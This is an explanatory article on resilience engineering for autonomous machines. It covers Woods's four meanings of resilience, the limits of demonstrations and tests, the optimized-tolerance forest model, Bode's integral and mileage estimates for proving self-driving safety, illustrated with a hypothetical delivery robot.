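# Resilience engineering and the design of autonomous systems for changing operating conditions

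## What is resilience engineering, and how does resilience differ from reliability?

Resilience engineering is the study and design of a system's ability to keep functioning when unexpected events occur. It began as a branch of safety research in the early 2000s, and its researchers have studied aviation, hospitals, space missions and, later, the operation of large internet services. By "system" they usually mean a group of people together with their equipment and procedures, such as a hospital emergency department. Engineers who build autonomous systems, meaning machines that choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction, have since taken an interest in the field. Their machines spend long periods in places where conditions change and nobody is present to notice.

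A hypothetical delivery robot that carries groceries along the pavements of one city district illustrates the main ideas. It almost never fails in dry weather, it copes with the specific intensities of rain its makers have tested, and it rights itself and carries on if a passer-by knocks it over. Then the city rebuilds the kerbs at its crossings, and within a morning the whole fleet has stopped at street corners, although everything the makers claimed about dry weather, rain and falls is still true.

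### Origins in accident research and cognitive systems engineering

According to Erik Hollnagel's preface to *Safety-II in Practice*, the first noted use of the term "resilience engineering" was in 2000. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, used it in a talk to NASA, which wanted better ways to manage risky missions after a series of accidents in space exploration. Hollnagel, a safety researcher, was working on related ideas at the time, and in October 2004 a small group of experts met in Söderköping, Sweden, to discuss them. The resulting book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, came out in 2006, edited by Hollnagel, Woods and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the book, Evans (2006) counted 21 papers and named the Swedish aviation and nuclear authorities as the meeting's sponsors.

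Its contributors were unhappy with how people learned from accidents. An investigator using a linear accident model traces events backwards from the crash to a broken part or a mistaken person, then recommends a fix for that link. The fix prepares the organisation for a repeat of the same accident, but not necessarily for a different one. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Prologue*, the opening of the 2006 volume, complained that hindsight had often, "some might say always", dominated efforts to improve safety. Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, also criticised the tabulation of errors and probabilistic risk management. They proposed that organisations should instead monitor and revise their models of risk while operating under economic pressure.

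The other root is cognitive systems engineering, which Hollnagel and Woods had proposed in the early 1980s. Earlier studies of people and machines dealt mainly with physical and physiological questions, such as whether an operator can reach the lever or read the dial (Hollnagel and Woods, *Cognitive systems engineering*, 1999). Hollnagel and Woods instead treated the person and the machine as one system that perceives, plans and acts. For the delivery robot, that system also includes the remote staff who answer its calls, the map it drives by and the workshop that repairs it. This wider view matters most in a new kind of failure, because the operators then have to improvise. If they improvise well, the whole system works again even though nobody designed it for that failure (Surfing Complexity, *dealing with new kinds of trouble*, 2021).

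According to SEBoK's *Resilience Engineering*, an annotation in a reference work for systems engineers, the 2006 book mostly concerns organisations and covers physical systems less. Applying the book's findings to a robot therefore needs separate justification. The field's findings also come largely from case studies. In *Resilience Engineering*, a critical review of the field's first twenty years by researchers who work in it, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) observe that most of its analysis is still done after the event, although the field set out to avoid hindsight.

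### Four uses of the word "resilience"

By 2015 the word "resilience" had become what Woods called "hyper-popular", and people were using it for quite different things. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, Woods (2015) sorted these uses into four concepts: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Each concept leads an engineer to ask a different question. Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, later matched each concept to measures for a power grid.

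| Use of the word | Question for the engineer | Power grid, after Eisenberg | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | After a disruption, how fast and how fully does normal work return? | Crews that repair failed equipment | Rights itself after a fall and finishes the trip |
| Robustness | Which disturbances, up to what size, leave performance intact? | Composite poles that survive storms | Keeps to its route in listed levels of rain |
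| Graceful extensibility | When events pass the system's limits, what can it draw on to keep going? | Backup generators in a blackout | Meets the new kerbs, finds a way round and calls for help |
| Sustained adaptability | Can the system go on adapting for years as conditions keep changing? | Microgrids that support new functions | The fleet, its staff and its software keep up with a changing city |

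Improving the answer to one question can worsen the answer to another. Eisenberg's example is the composite pole, which withstands weather better than a wooden one but costs more and is harder to replace when it falls. A heavier robot that resists toppling would likewise be harder to set upright.

The table also shows how easily one example can fit two categories. A utility that installs a generator because it expects blackouts has prepared for a known event, which closely resembles robustness. The generator becomes an example of graceful extensibility when staff use it to get through something they had not planned for. Woods defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its limits, and he has since built a general theory on the concept. One of his cases is the hospital emergency department. After a mass-casualty event, staff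 reorganise, change their priorities, borrow resources and keep treating patients well beyond their normal load.

This ability has to exist before anyone needs it. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) describes a system that has it as "poised to adapt", and gives the space shuttle's control room as an example. Its controllers constantly rehearsed anomalies, while expecting that the next real one would match none of those they had practised. The rehearsals built skill at handling anomalies in general. Woods adds that adapting need not mean changing the plan. A controller who re-checks the plan, finds that it still fits and carries on has used the same ability. This suggests a modest first requirement for the delivery robot, which is to be able to detect when its usual way of crossing a road has stopped working.

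Woods sees graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability as resilience engineering's distinctive contributions. Rebound and robustness had established methods long before 2004, and he considers it misleading to relabel robustness as resilience because robustness already has a settled technical meaning.

### Reliability, robustness and brittleness

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. It can fall sharply as the stated time increases. If a delivery robot completes 99.5% of its dry-weather trips without help, and failures on separate trips are independent, its chance of completing 200 such trips without a failure is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

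The stated conditions matter even more. Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, an article about crewless ships, recommend assessing risk under all applicable conditions and weighting each by how likely it is. For the robot, write P(c) for the share of trips that take place in condition c and R(c) for the success rate in that condition. Then

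R = Σ P(c) · R(c).

If 70% of trips are dry, 25% take place in light rain with 98% success, and 5% in the heaviest listed rain with 90% success, R is 0.70 × 0.995 + 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 98.65%. This sum leaves out the new kerbs, because the makers have neither a success rate for them nor an estimate of how often the robot will meet them. The figure is therefore correct only for the city as it was before the new kerbs. A successful trial run has the same limitation to a greater degree, because it covers only one day's conditions. Woods calls this Doyle's catch, after the control theorist John Doyle.

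A system is robust if it preserves a stated property under every disturbance in a stated set. For example, the robot might be required to stay upright and on its route in any rain up to 10 millimetres an hour. Reliability, by contrast, is a probability, and a system can be robust without being reliable, or the reverse. A robot may handle all of that rain and still be unreliable because its motors burn out every week, while a robot with an excellent dry-weather record may stop in light rain.

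Brittleness is a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. Two fleets that both score 98.65% for reliability can differ in how brittle they are. When the new kerbs arrive, robots in the first fleet back away after a failed attempt, try a longer route along streets with the old kerbs and report the blocked crossing to the others. Deliveries run late. Robots in the second fleet all halt at the kerb at the same crossings, and deliveries stop. The two fleets had the same reliability figure before the kerbs changed, but the first was more resilient in Woods's sense because it could keep delivering when conditions changed.

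Gorman and Payne think the concept of reliability can be extended to cover some of this. Engineers traditionally calculate a system's reliability with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of the parts into one for the whole. The method suits a machine that follows a fixed procedure. An autonomous machine works in a closed loop, sensing the effects of its actions and correcting them, so its response to a fault changes how serious the fault becomes. A wheel slip is trivial if the robot detects it at once but serious if the robot drives on into the road. A fault tree treats the probability and severity of a failure as separate, but in such a machine they are generally linked. Gorman and Payne therefore keep reliability as the goal and add measures of how much rarer disruptions become (prevention), how far capability falls when one occurs (response), and how much capability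 returns and how quickly (recovery).

These measures are useful, and engineers can obtain them from tests. But each compares disruptions of a similar kind or size, so someone must already have described the disruption. In Woods's terms, they capture robustness and rebound. Gorman and Payne recognise that an unanticipated event can also force the machine to regain control with very little information, but their three measures do not cover this case.

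### Events within the design basis and beyond it

A design basis is the set of events and conditions that a design must handle. The term comes from nuclear power, where designers specify in advance, for example, how strong an earthquake the plant must survive, and then show that it would. Anything outside the set is beyond the design basis. The robot's design basis includes the listed rain, a fall and perhaps a failed wheel motor. Rain twice as heavy as the heaviest listed is beyond the design basis because it exceeds a listed limit, while the new kerbs are beyond it because they are a type of condition the list doesn't include.

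Events beyond the design basis can be common. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes events that challenge a system's limits as a form of "model surprise", because they violate the design's assumptions about the world, however often they occur. The new kerbs are beyond the design basis even though the robot meets them on every trip once they are built, whereas a flood that comes once in fifty years is within it if the designers allowed for it.

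Engineers of autonomous vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they intend an automated system to operate. For the robot, the domain might be pavements in this district, in daylight, at walking pace, with rain up to 10 millimetres an hour. A design basis also includes faults and mishaps that occur within those conditions. Operators use the domain to decide when to send the robot out, much as the user of an ordinary product checks the warnings in the manual. Gorman and Payne point out that this arrangement depends on a user who keeps checking, and an autonomous machine on a long trip may not have one. A written domain can also leave out a condition that the system depends on. In the kerb example, the morning was dry and bright, and every robot was in the right district at the right speed, but the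 fleet stopped because an assumption that nobody had written down turned out to be false.

A risk analyst could fairly object that somebody should have foreseen the change, since cities rebuild kerbs all the time and a better hazard analysis would have listed the possibility. After the incident the makers will surely add kerbs to the list, which brings them inside the design basis. But the makers have limited time and money to spend on the list, and the city keeps changing after they finish it, so somebody or something has to cope with each new condition until the next revision. In 2000 Jean Carlson and John Doyle, whose work Woods cites, also described how optimising a system against the disturbances its designers had in mind can leave it more fragile to others. Several schools of design disagree about how far designers should lengthen the list and how far they should build for what is not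 on it.

The list also goes out of date. A delivery fleet in its fifth year may have new wheels, a third generation of software, fewer remote staff and a different street plan, while its design basis still dates from the first year. Sustained adaptability concerns a system's whole life cycle, from requirements through design, deployment and changes to retirement, whereas the other three uses of "resilience" can each apply to a single incident.

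### Does "resilience" mean too many things?

Researchers disagree about what resilience is. Some mean an ability, others the process that follows a disruption, and others a measured quantity such as the speed of recovery. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) cites one review that compared 251 definitions, along with critics who call the term a buzzword or say it has a "poor scientific status". *Resilience definitions*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), lists bouncing back, absorbing shocks and adapting as possible elements of a definition.

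The confusion also exists within the field. Evans's review of the founding book described resilience as "robustness to hazards", an equation Woods later called misleading. Hollnagel's working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* includes any effective adjustment before, during or after a disturbance, which is broad enough to cover all four of Woods's uses of the term. Herrera and colleagues ask whether having so many views of the concept will make it meaningless.

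Using a separate word for each sense of "resilience" removes most of the ambiguity. Nobody can check the claim "Our robot is resilient to rain", but a tester can check "Our robot is robust to rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, in that it stays upright and on its route", and a reader can see that this claim doesn't cover kerbs. Claims about rebound become testable in the same way when they specify the disruption, the level of recovery and the time it takes, as do claims about reliability when they specify the function, the duration and the conditions.

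It works less well for graceful extensibility, since nobody can list in advance the surprises a system should survive. An engineer can still ask what the robot can fall back on when its usual behaviour fails, such as a second route, a person to call, or enough battery to wait. Some critics argue that resilience management adds nothing to ordinary risk management. Mentges and colleagues take a middle position, in which risk management deals with specific, foreseeable threats and resilience management builds a general ability to deal with disruptions as they emerge. On that view, the kerbs called for both. A risk analyst might have foreseen them, and if not, a fleet with some way of coping would have kept delivering.

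## What does a successful demonstration leave unproven?

Suppose the makers of the delivery robot demonstrate it to some investors. The robot leaves a bakery, crosses two streets, waits for a pushchair to pass and delivers a loaf on time. This shows that the robot can do the job under at least one set of conditions, which refutes any claim that no machine could do it. But a city that wants to buy a fleet needs evidence for a much stronger claim, that the robot succeeds under all or nearly all the conditions it is likely to meet.

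### Where Doyle's catch comes from

Woods calls the gap between these two claims Doyle's catch. Writers usually explain it with a two-sentence quotation, but the sentences come from different papers. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, wrote that simulation and rapid prototyping tools had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The usual quotation, which Woods used in a 2016 article on the risks of autonomy, continues that the real world is far from ideal, so a system needs enough robustness to close the gap.

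The 2010 paper continues differently, with a sentence about how engineers are much better at designing and deploying networked devices than at predicting how those devices will behave together in use. The sentence about closing the gap comes almost word for word from Alderson and Doyle's *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?*, a 2007 conference paper. The earlier paper mentions only simulation. The 2010 paper added the reference to prototyping tools, which extends the point to physical demonstrations like the bakery run. Both papers are about infrastructure such as the internet, and Woods applied the idea to autonomous machines.

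CSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes how developers train a model of a vehicle in simulation, transfer what it has learned to the physical vehicle, and then find that the vehicle is brittle in situations the simulation lacked. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap.

### A definition of robustness with four blanks

An engineer can't test whether a system is robust enough without knowing what it must be robust to. In their definition of robustness, Alderson and Doyle put the system, the property and the set of disturbances in square brackets to show that the engineer has to fill them in. The engineer also needs a measure of invariance, a rule for how much change still counts as "the same".

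| Blank | A possible entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| System | The robot with its current software, the district map and two remote staff |
| Property | It reaches the customer and enters the road only at crossings |
| Set of disturbances | Rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, or one failed wheel motor |
| Measure of invariance | Every trip meets the property, and no trip takes more than a fifth longer than usual |

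Changing any entry makes a different claim that needs its own evidence. If the company cuts the remote staff from two to none, for example, the old test results describe a different system. Alderson and Doyle point out that a claim of fragility needs the same four entries. Without those entries, calling a whole system robust can only mean that its designers handled the trade-offs well. Alderson and Doyle also count reliability as robustness to component failure, which is a looser use of the word than usual.

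A demonstration usually leaves the third blank empty because nobody recorded the disturbances that occurred during it. *Evaluating Autonomy* (Castillo-Effen, 2023), a talk at a robotics workshop named "It Works Really Well!", placed one requirement for an autonomous vehicle in two contexts. The vehicle met the requirement in one and failed it in the other, so "works really well" has no definite meaning unless the context is specified.

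### How much of the machine does a demonstration need?

Alderson and Doyle also argue that making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work across variations in its surroundings and parts. This explains why demonstrations can come so early in a project. One of their examples is a building in a virtual world such as Second Life. It can have the same rooms and appearance as a real building, but it needs no insulation, drains or load-bearing frame, because there is no weather or gravity to resist. Another is the Boeing 777 airliner. A wind tunnel or a fairly simple computer model captures the basics of its flight in ideal conditions, but most of the complexity is in the control systems that keep it flying in bad conditions with imperfect parts.

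The delivery robot needs a camera, a map, a route planner and motors to complete the bakery run. To operate for a year, it also needs to detect a dirty lens, handle a lost satellite signal, respond to a child sitting on it, and tell which of these problems is occurring. The demonstration showed investors none of these additional abilities, and the robot may not have had them.

The claim is plausible, but Alderson and Doyle support it with examples and don't measure the fraction. They could hardly have measured it, since they also say that complexity has no universally accepted definition. The claim therefore can't be used to estimate progress, for example by assuming that a working demonstration means a tenth of the work is done. It is safer to conclude that a demonstration is weak evidence about the remaining work, because its makers could have built it without starting on most of that work.

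The extra machinery also brings new weaknesses. Suppose the makers add a monitor that halts the robot whenever the camera and the map show the pavement ending in different places. The monitor keeps a robot with a faulty map from driving into traffic, but it also halts the whole fleet after the city rebuilds the kerbs. Alderson and Doyle call such systems "robust yet fragile". They consider automated control the main source of this pattern, since the mechanisms that protect a system in normal operation can do great harm when they fail or are hijacked. Over the years, such fixes can also lead to a spiral of growing complexity.

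Two formal results make the idea more exact. One concerns a design tuned to expected hazards, and the other concerns feedback control.

### A forest tuned to the expected sparks

The first result comes from Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, who modelled a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each with or without a tree. A single spark lands somewhere. If it hits an empty site, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burned every tree in that connected patch. The forester wants to maximise the yield, which is the average share of sites that still have a tree afterwards:

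Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩,

where ρ is the share of sites planted and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns.

If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with the density ρ up to a critical value. Above that density, the trees join into one enormous patch and the yield falls towards zero. A forester who knows the probability of a spark at each site can do much better by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. One of the methods Carlson and Doyle tried adds trees one at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield, and it produced yields above 0.9. The resulting layouts have many firebreaks and small patches where sparks are likely, and large patches where sparks are rare.

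A smaller forest shows why this works and how it fails. It has 180 trees, half in the west and half in the east, and enough firebreaks to make ten patches. Sparks land in the west 99% of the time. The best plan divides the west into nine patches of 10 trees and leaves the east as one patch of 90. The expected loss per spark is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 90, or 10.8 trees, compared with 18 for ten equal patches. If the climate changes so that sparks are equally likely to land in either half, the same plan loses an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90, or 50 trees, while equal patches still lose 18.

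In Carlson and Doyle's grid, too, when sparks start to land evenly on a layout tuned to an uneven pattern, large fires become more common than small ones. The tuned layout is also sensitive to construction errors, because a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. A random forest has a poor yield at high density, but changing where the sparks land doesn't affect that yield.

A demonstration of the tuned forest would go very well as long as the sparks fell in the expected places. Repeating the demonstration wouldn't show how the forest handles other spark patterns, since each run would use the pattern the forester designed for.

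A designer may not have to give up much to avoid this. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, objected that maximising average yield is a questionable goal even when the sparks do not move, because it allows occasional ruinous fires. They assumed a forester who weights large losses more heavily than small ones. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate aversion to large losses, and to 0.888 with a stronger one, while very large fires became much rarer. They conjectured that such a forest would also cope better with moved sparks and faulty firebreaks, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this.

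The conjecture holds in the 180-tree forest. If the forester moves one firebreak from west to east, leaving eight patches in the west and two in the east, the expected loss under the original sparks rises from 10.8 trees to about 11.6. When the sparks are spread evenly, the expected loss is about 28 trees, compared with 50 under the original layout. Carlson and Doyle mention backing off from the peak yield as a common engineering strategy.

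The model assumes that the forester knows the spark probabilities exactly, that one spark falls, that fire spreads only between neighbours, and that nobody fights the fire or moves a firebreak once the fire has started. Carlson and Doyle say that they do not mean it to represent any specific system, and that it is at best remotely connected with forest management. They also used it to explain why the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law, a pattern with many small events and a few enormous ones. That explanation has held up less well. Newman and colleagues note that the predicted distribution of fire sizes is quite different from that of real forest fires, and *Re-inventing Willis* criticizes Carlson and Doyle for having to assume three other power laws in their general version to obtain one. Neither criticism affects the point about moved sparks, which requires only a design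 that concentrates protection where the designer expects trouble.

### Bode's integral

In the forest, a small sacrifice bought a good deal of protection. Feedback control has a stricter limit, which the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered.

A feedback controller measures an error and acts to reduce it. The delivery robot measures how far it has drifted from the middle of the pavement and steers back. Disturbances come at different frequencies. A steady crosswind is a low-frequency disturbance, while the joints between paving slabs jolt the wheels several times a second. The sensitivity function S describes the effect of feedback at each frequency ω. If |S| is 0.5 at some frequency, feedback halves the error that a disturbance at that frequency would otherwise cause, and if |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. Feedback can make an error worse because the correction takes time. When a disturbance reverses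 quickly, the robot may still be steering left after the disturbance has begun to push it left.

Bode showed that, under conditions set out below,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas must cancel exactly. A designer can choose where to improve performance but has to accept equal deterioration elsewhere. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. Stein (2003), a control engineer with long experience at Honeywell, compared the designer to a ditch digger who moves dirt around but never gets rid of any.

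According to Stein, a designer cannot hide the deterioration by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies, even though the range of frequencies is infinite. The controller, motors and machine would have to respond very precisely over that whole range, and physical hardware does not do this beyond a certain frequency. He calls this limit the available bandwidth. It depends on the hardware, and no choice of control software changes it. Nearly all of the improvement and deterioration have to fit below it.

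Suppose the robot's steering responds faithfully up to 3 hertz, and the makers tune it to halve every disturbance below 2 hertz. Amplification between 2 and 3 hertz has to balance that reduction, so ln|S| must average 2 ln 2 in that band, which makes |S| equal to 4 if the amplification is spread evenly. The robot tracks well on the smooth asphalt outside the bakery, where only slow disturbances occur. On a street with paving slabs half a metre long, its wheels hit 2.5 joints a second at 1.25 metres a second, and its steering makes the resulting wobble four times as large as it would be with no feedback. If the makers tuned the steering by watching demonstrations on asphalt, each improvement they saw there would have made the wobble on paving slabs worse, without any sign of it in the demonstrations.

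If a machine would fall over or diverge without control, the total is greater than zero, so feedback does more harm than good when summed over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ).

Here each pᵢ is an unstable pole, a number whose real part gives the speed at which the uncontrolled machine runs away from its intended state. Stein's illustration is a person balancing a stick on one hand. A stick of length L with its weight at the top has an unstable pole at √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a shorter stick falls away faster. If Ω is the available bandwidth and the person spreads the deterioration evenly below it, the best achievable sensitivity is

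|S| = exp(π√(g/L) / Ω).

Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at roughly 2 hertz, or about 12.5 radians a second. The formula then gives 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At 12, a slight hand tremor is enough to make the stick fall. A film of someone balancing a broom is therefore poor evidence that they could balance a pencil, although the task looks the same. Stein warned that automated design tools can hide this limit from designers until the real machine powers up. He discusses the 1989 crash of a Gripen fighter prototype as an accident that can be traced at least partly to the control system.

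The exact balance also depends on several conditions. The loop must be linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, its behaviour must not change over time, and it must be stable with feedback. For the total to be zero, the loop must also be stable without feedback, and its response must fall off steeply at high frequencies, which requires at least two more poles than zeros. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give an example with only one more pole than zeros, L(s) = (s + 1)/s². Its integral is −π/2, so the improvement exceeds the deterioration. They show that in general the total depends on how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

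This weakens the claim that every gain brings an equal loss, though probably not by much for real machines. According to Stein, the response of physical hardware eventually falls off steeply, and a model with a gentler slope leaves out whatever causes this. Digital controllers, which most robots use, face a similar constraint. Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive it in a companion paper on controllers that act at discrete moments, and it depends on the unstable poles.

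### Do these limits apply to organisations?

These results don't prove that every organisation that becomes robust to one thing must become fragile to another. A hospital or a delivery company has no sensitivity function to integrate, and its behaviour doesn't stay fixed, as the results require, because staff change rules that stop working. Alderson and Doyle say that theorems such as Bode's rest on largely separate assumptions, which makes them "a poor foundation for an integrated theory of robustness". They also set aside human and policy issues, while admitting that these can dominate the technology.

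A designer can also remove some fragility without losing anything elsewhere. Alderson and Doyle call this fragility gratuitous. A loose battery connector, for example, makes the robot fragile to bumps, and tightening it doesn't make the robot perform worse in the rain.

The forest model applies to organisations better than the integral does. A fleet manager who stations repair vans according to last year's breakdowns is planning much as the forester did, and will do badly if breakdowns move to another part of the city. But vans can drive to the new area if someone notices the change and has the authority to send them. The model also has a single owner who optimises the whole forest, which few organisations have. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes a version in which many self-interested players decide independently, which is closer to a city of separate firms and agencies.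 An organisation can use the result to ask which pattern of trouble its planners had in mind and what happens if that pattern changes.

### Twenty conditions and 1,048,576 combinations

Testing is also difficult because conditions combine. Suppose twenty conditions might matter to the delivery robot and each has two values, such as whether the pavement is wet or dry and whether the battery is full or half full. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing each one once, at ten minutes a run, would take about twenty years without a break.

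The people who arrange a demonstration fix most of the operating conditions, often without realizing it, when they pick a dry morning, a familiar route and a freshly charged robot. If there are twenty conditions with two possible states each, and they fix fifteen, the demonstration can cover at most 32 of the 1,048,576 combinations, or one in 32,768, however often they repeat it.

This fraction overstates the problem in one respect, because some combinations are much more common than others. If each of the fifteen fixed conditions has its demonstration value on 95% of real trips, independently of the rest, then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, of real trips fall within the 32 combinations. That makes the demonstration fairly representative of ordinary service, but the other 54% of trips include at least one condition the investors never saw, even though each such condition is uncommon on its own.

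Many faults require only one or two particular conditions, such as a wet lens in the dark. Software testers can therefore look for them by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. For twenty two-valued conditions, this takes only eight runs.

Each condition has two values, "off" and "on". In the first of the eight runs, every condition is off. The tester switches each condition on in four of the other seven runs, never using the same four for two conditions. There are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven, which is more than enough for twenty conditions. For example, if "wet" is on in runs 2, 3, 4 and 5, and "dark" is on in runs 2, 3, 6 and 7, the robot meets wet and dark together in runs 2 and 3, wet and light in runs 4 and 5, dry and dark in runs 6 and 7, and dry and light in runs 1 and 8. Every other pair of conditions also occurs in all four combinations. Any two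 groups of four runs out of seven overlap, so both conditions are on in at least one run. Because the groups differ, each condition is also on in at least one run where the other is off, and both are off in the first run.

Twenty conditions make 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 760. The eight runs cover all of them. The demonstration never changes fifteen of the conditions, so it would cover only 295 even if the makers ran all 32 combinations it allows. This is a strong reason to choose the conditions deliberately when the testing budget is limited.

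The method has limits even for listed conditions. Any five of them have 32 possible combinations, and eight runs can cover at most eight, so a fault that needs five particular values together may well go undetected. A run can also succeed by luck if the fault is intermittent. Testers can cover triples or larger groups with more runs, and they can add random inputs. Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots seminar with Michael Wagner* recommends automated robustness testing of this kind, on the grounds that the range of inputs matters more for software than how long it runs. Random inputs can include values that nobody would have thought to choose, but only for the quantities that the test program varies. If the simulator draws every kerb at the old height, random inputs will not test the system on kerbs of a new height.

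Whether the kerbs were old or new would have been a twenty-first condition. Nobody listed it, so all eight runs would have taken place on old kerbs, as would all 1,048,576 runs of the twenty-year programme. Testing it would have needed no extra runs, because eight are enough for up to 35 conditions.

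## How much can testing show about rare and unseen conditions?

Before buying a fleet, the city may ask the delivery robot's makers how often a robot drives into the road by mistake. The makers run 3,000 trips and it never happens. The rate could still be above zero, because a robot that made this mistake once in 10,000 trips on average would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trips without it. A statistician can calculate how high the rate might be, but the calculation rests on assumptions that often fail in service.

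### The 3/n rule

Suppose every trip has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and the outcome of one trip has no influence on any other. The chance that n trips all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n successes can reject any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely. The usual threshold is 5%, and the largest p that survives it satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

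p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 successful trips, the makers can claim with 95% confidence that a robot drives into the road on at most one trip in 1,000. If the robot had driven into the road on one of those trips, the limit would have been about 4.7/3,000, or one trip in 630.

"95% confidence" means that a robot whose failure rate exceeds the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

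The same rule appears in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles when no component is broken. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard sets the test distance at −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle that exceeds that rate. With α at 5%, the distance is about 3/A. The vehicle fails if it behaves hazardously once over that distance, and the developer must also argue that the test route covers the relevant conditions.

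### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

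Kalra and Paddock called this a lower bound, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. They also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% better than human drivers.

| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
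| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same 100 cars could produce the crash figures within one month to three years, long before they could produce evidence about deaths. Estimating deaths from crashes assumes that an automated car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's, but a car might avoid thousands of minor crashes and still have one rare fault that is usually fatal. The human benchmark also fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the old rate could fall short of the new one.

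These figures concern proof before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might not be possible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were on the roads. Researchers can count a fleet's crashes once it is in public service, but those counts aren't available when deciding whether to release it. A contributor Les quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, compared the situation with airliners. Regulators can see afterwards that most large types have had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

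### Ten kinds of surprise or ten thousand

Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that a car may not become safe even if it drives for a long time and its developers fix every failure they find. In his view, this depends on how many different kinds of surprise cause the failures.

Suppose a self-driving car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles in each of two cities. In the uniform city, the surprises come in 10 equally common kinds, while in the varied city they come in 10,000 equally rare kinds. The car meets about 100 surprises in 100 million miles in each city, so the failure rates look identical.

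In the uniform city, each kind appears about 10 times. The chance that a particular kind never appears is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so almost no risk remains once the developers have fixed every kind they saw. In the varied city, each kind has only a 1% chance of appearing. The developers see and fix about 100 kinds, nearly all of which appear only once. The other 9,900 remain, so the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Koopman's own example uses a billion miles and either 100 or 100,000 kinds of surprise, with similar results.

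A distribution has a heavy tail when rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on the slide that applied the phrase to real roads. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much.

The example's assumption that each fix covers only one kind is pessimistic. Correcting the software after it misses a child in a yellow raincoat may also help it detect people in other unusual clothes. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his argument, Koopman accepts that generalising from observed events in this way will help. But even if every fix in the varied city also dealt with nine related kinds, 100 fixes would remove only about 10% of the risk. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that no fix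 introduces a new fault.

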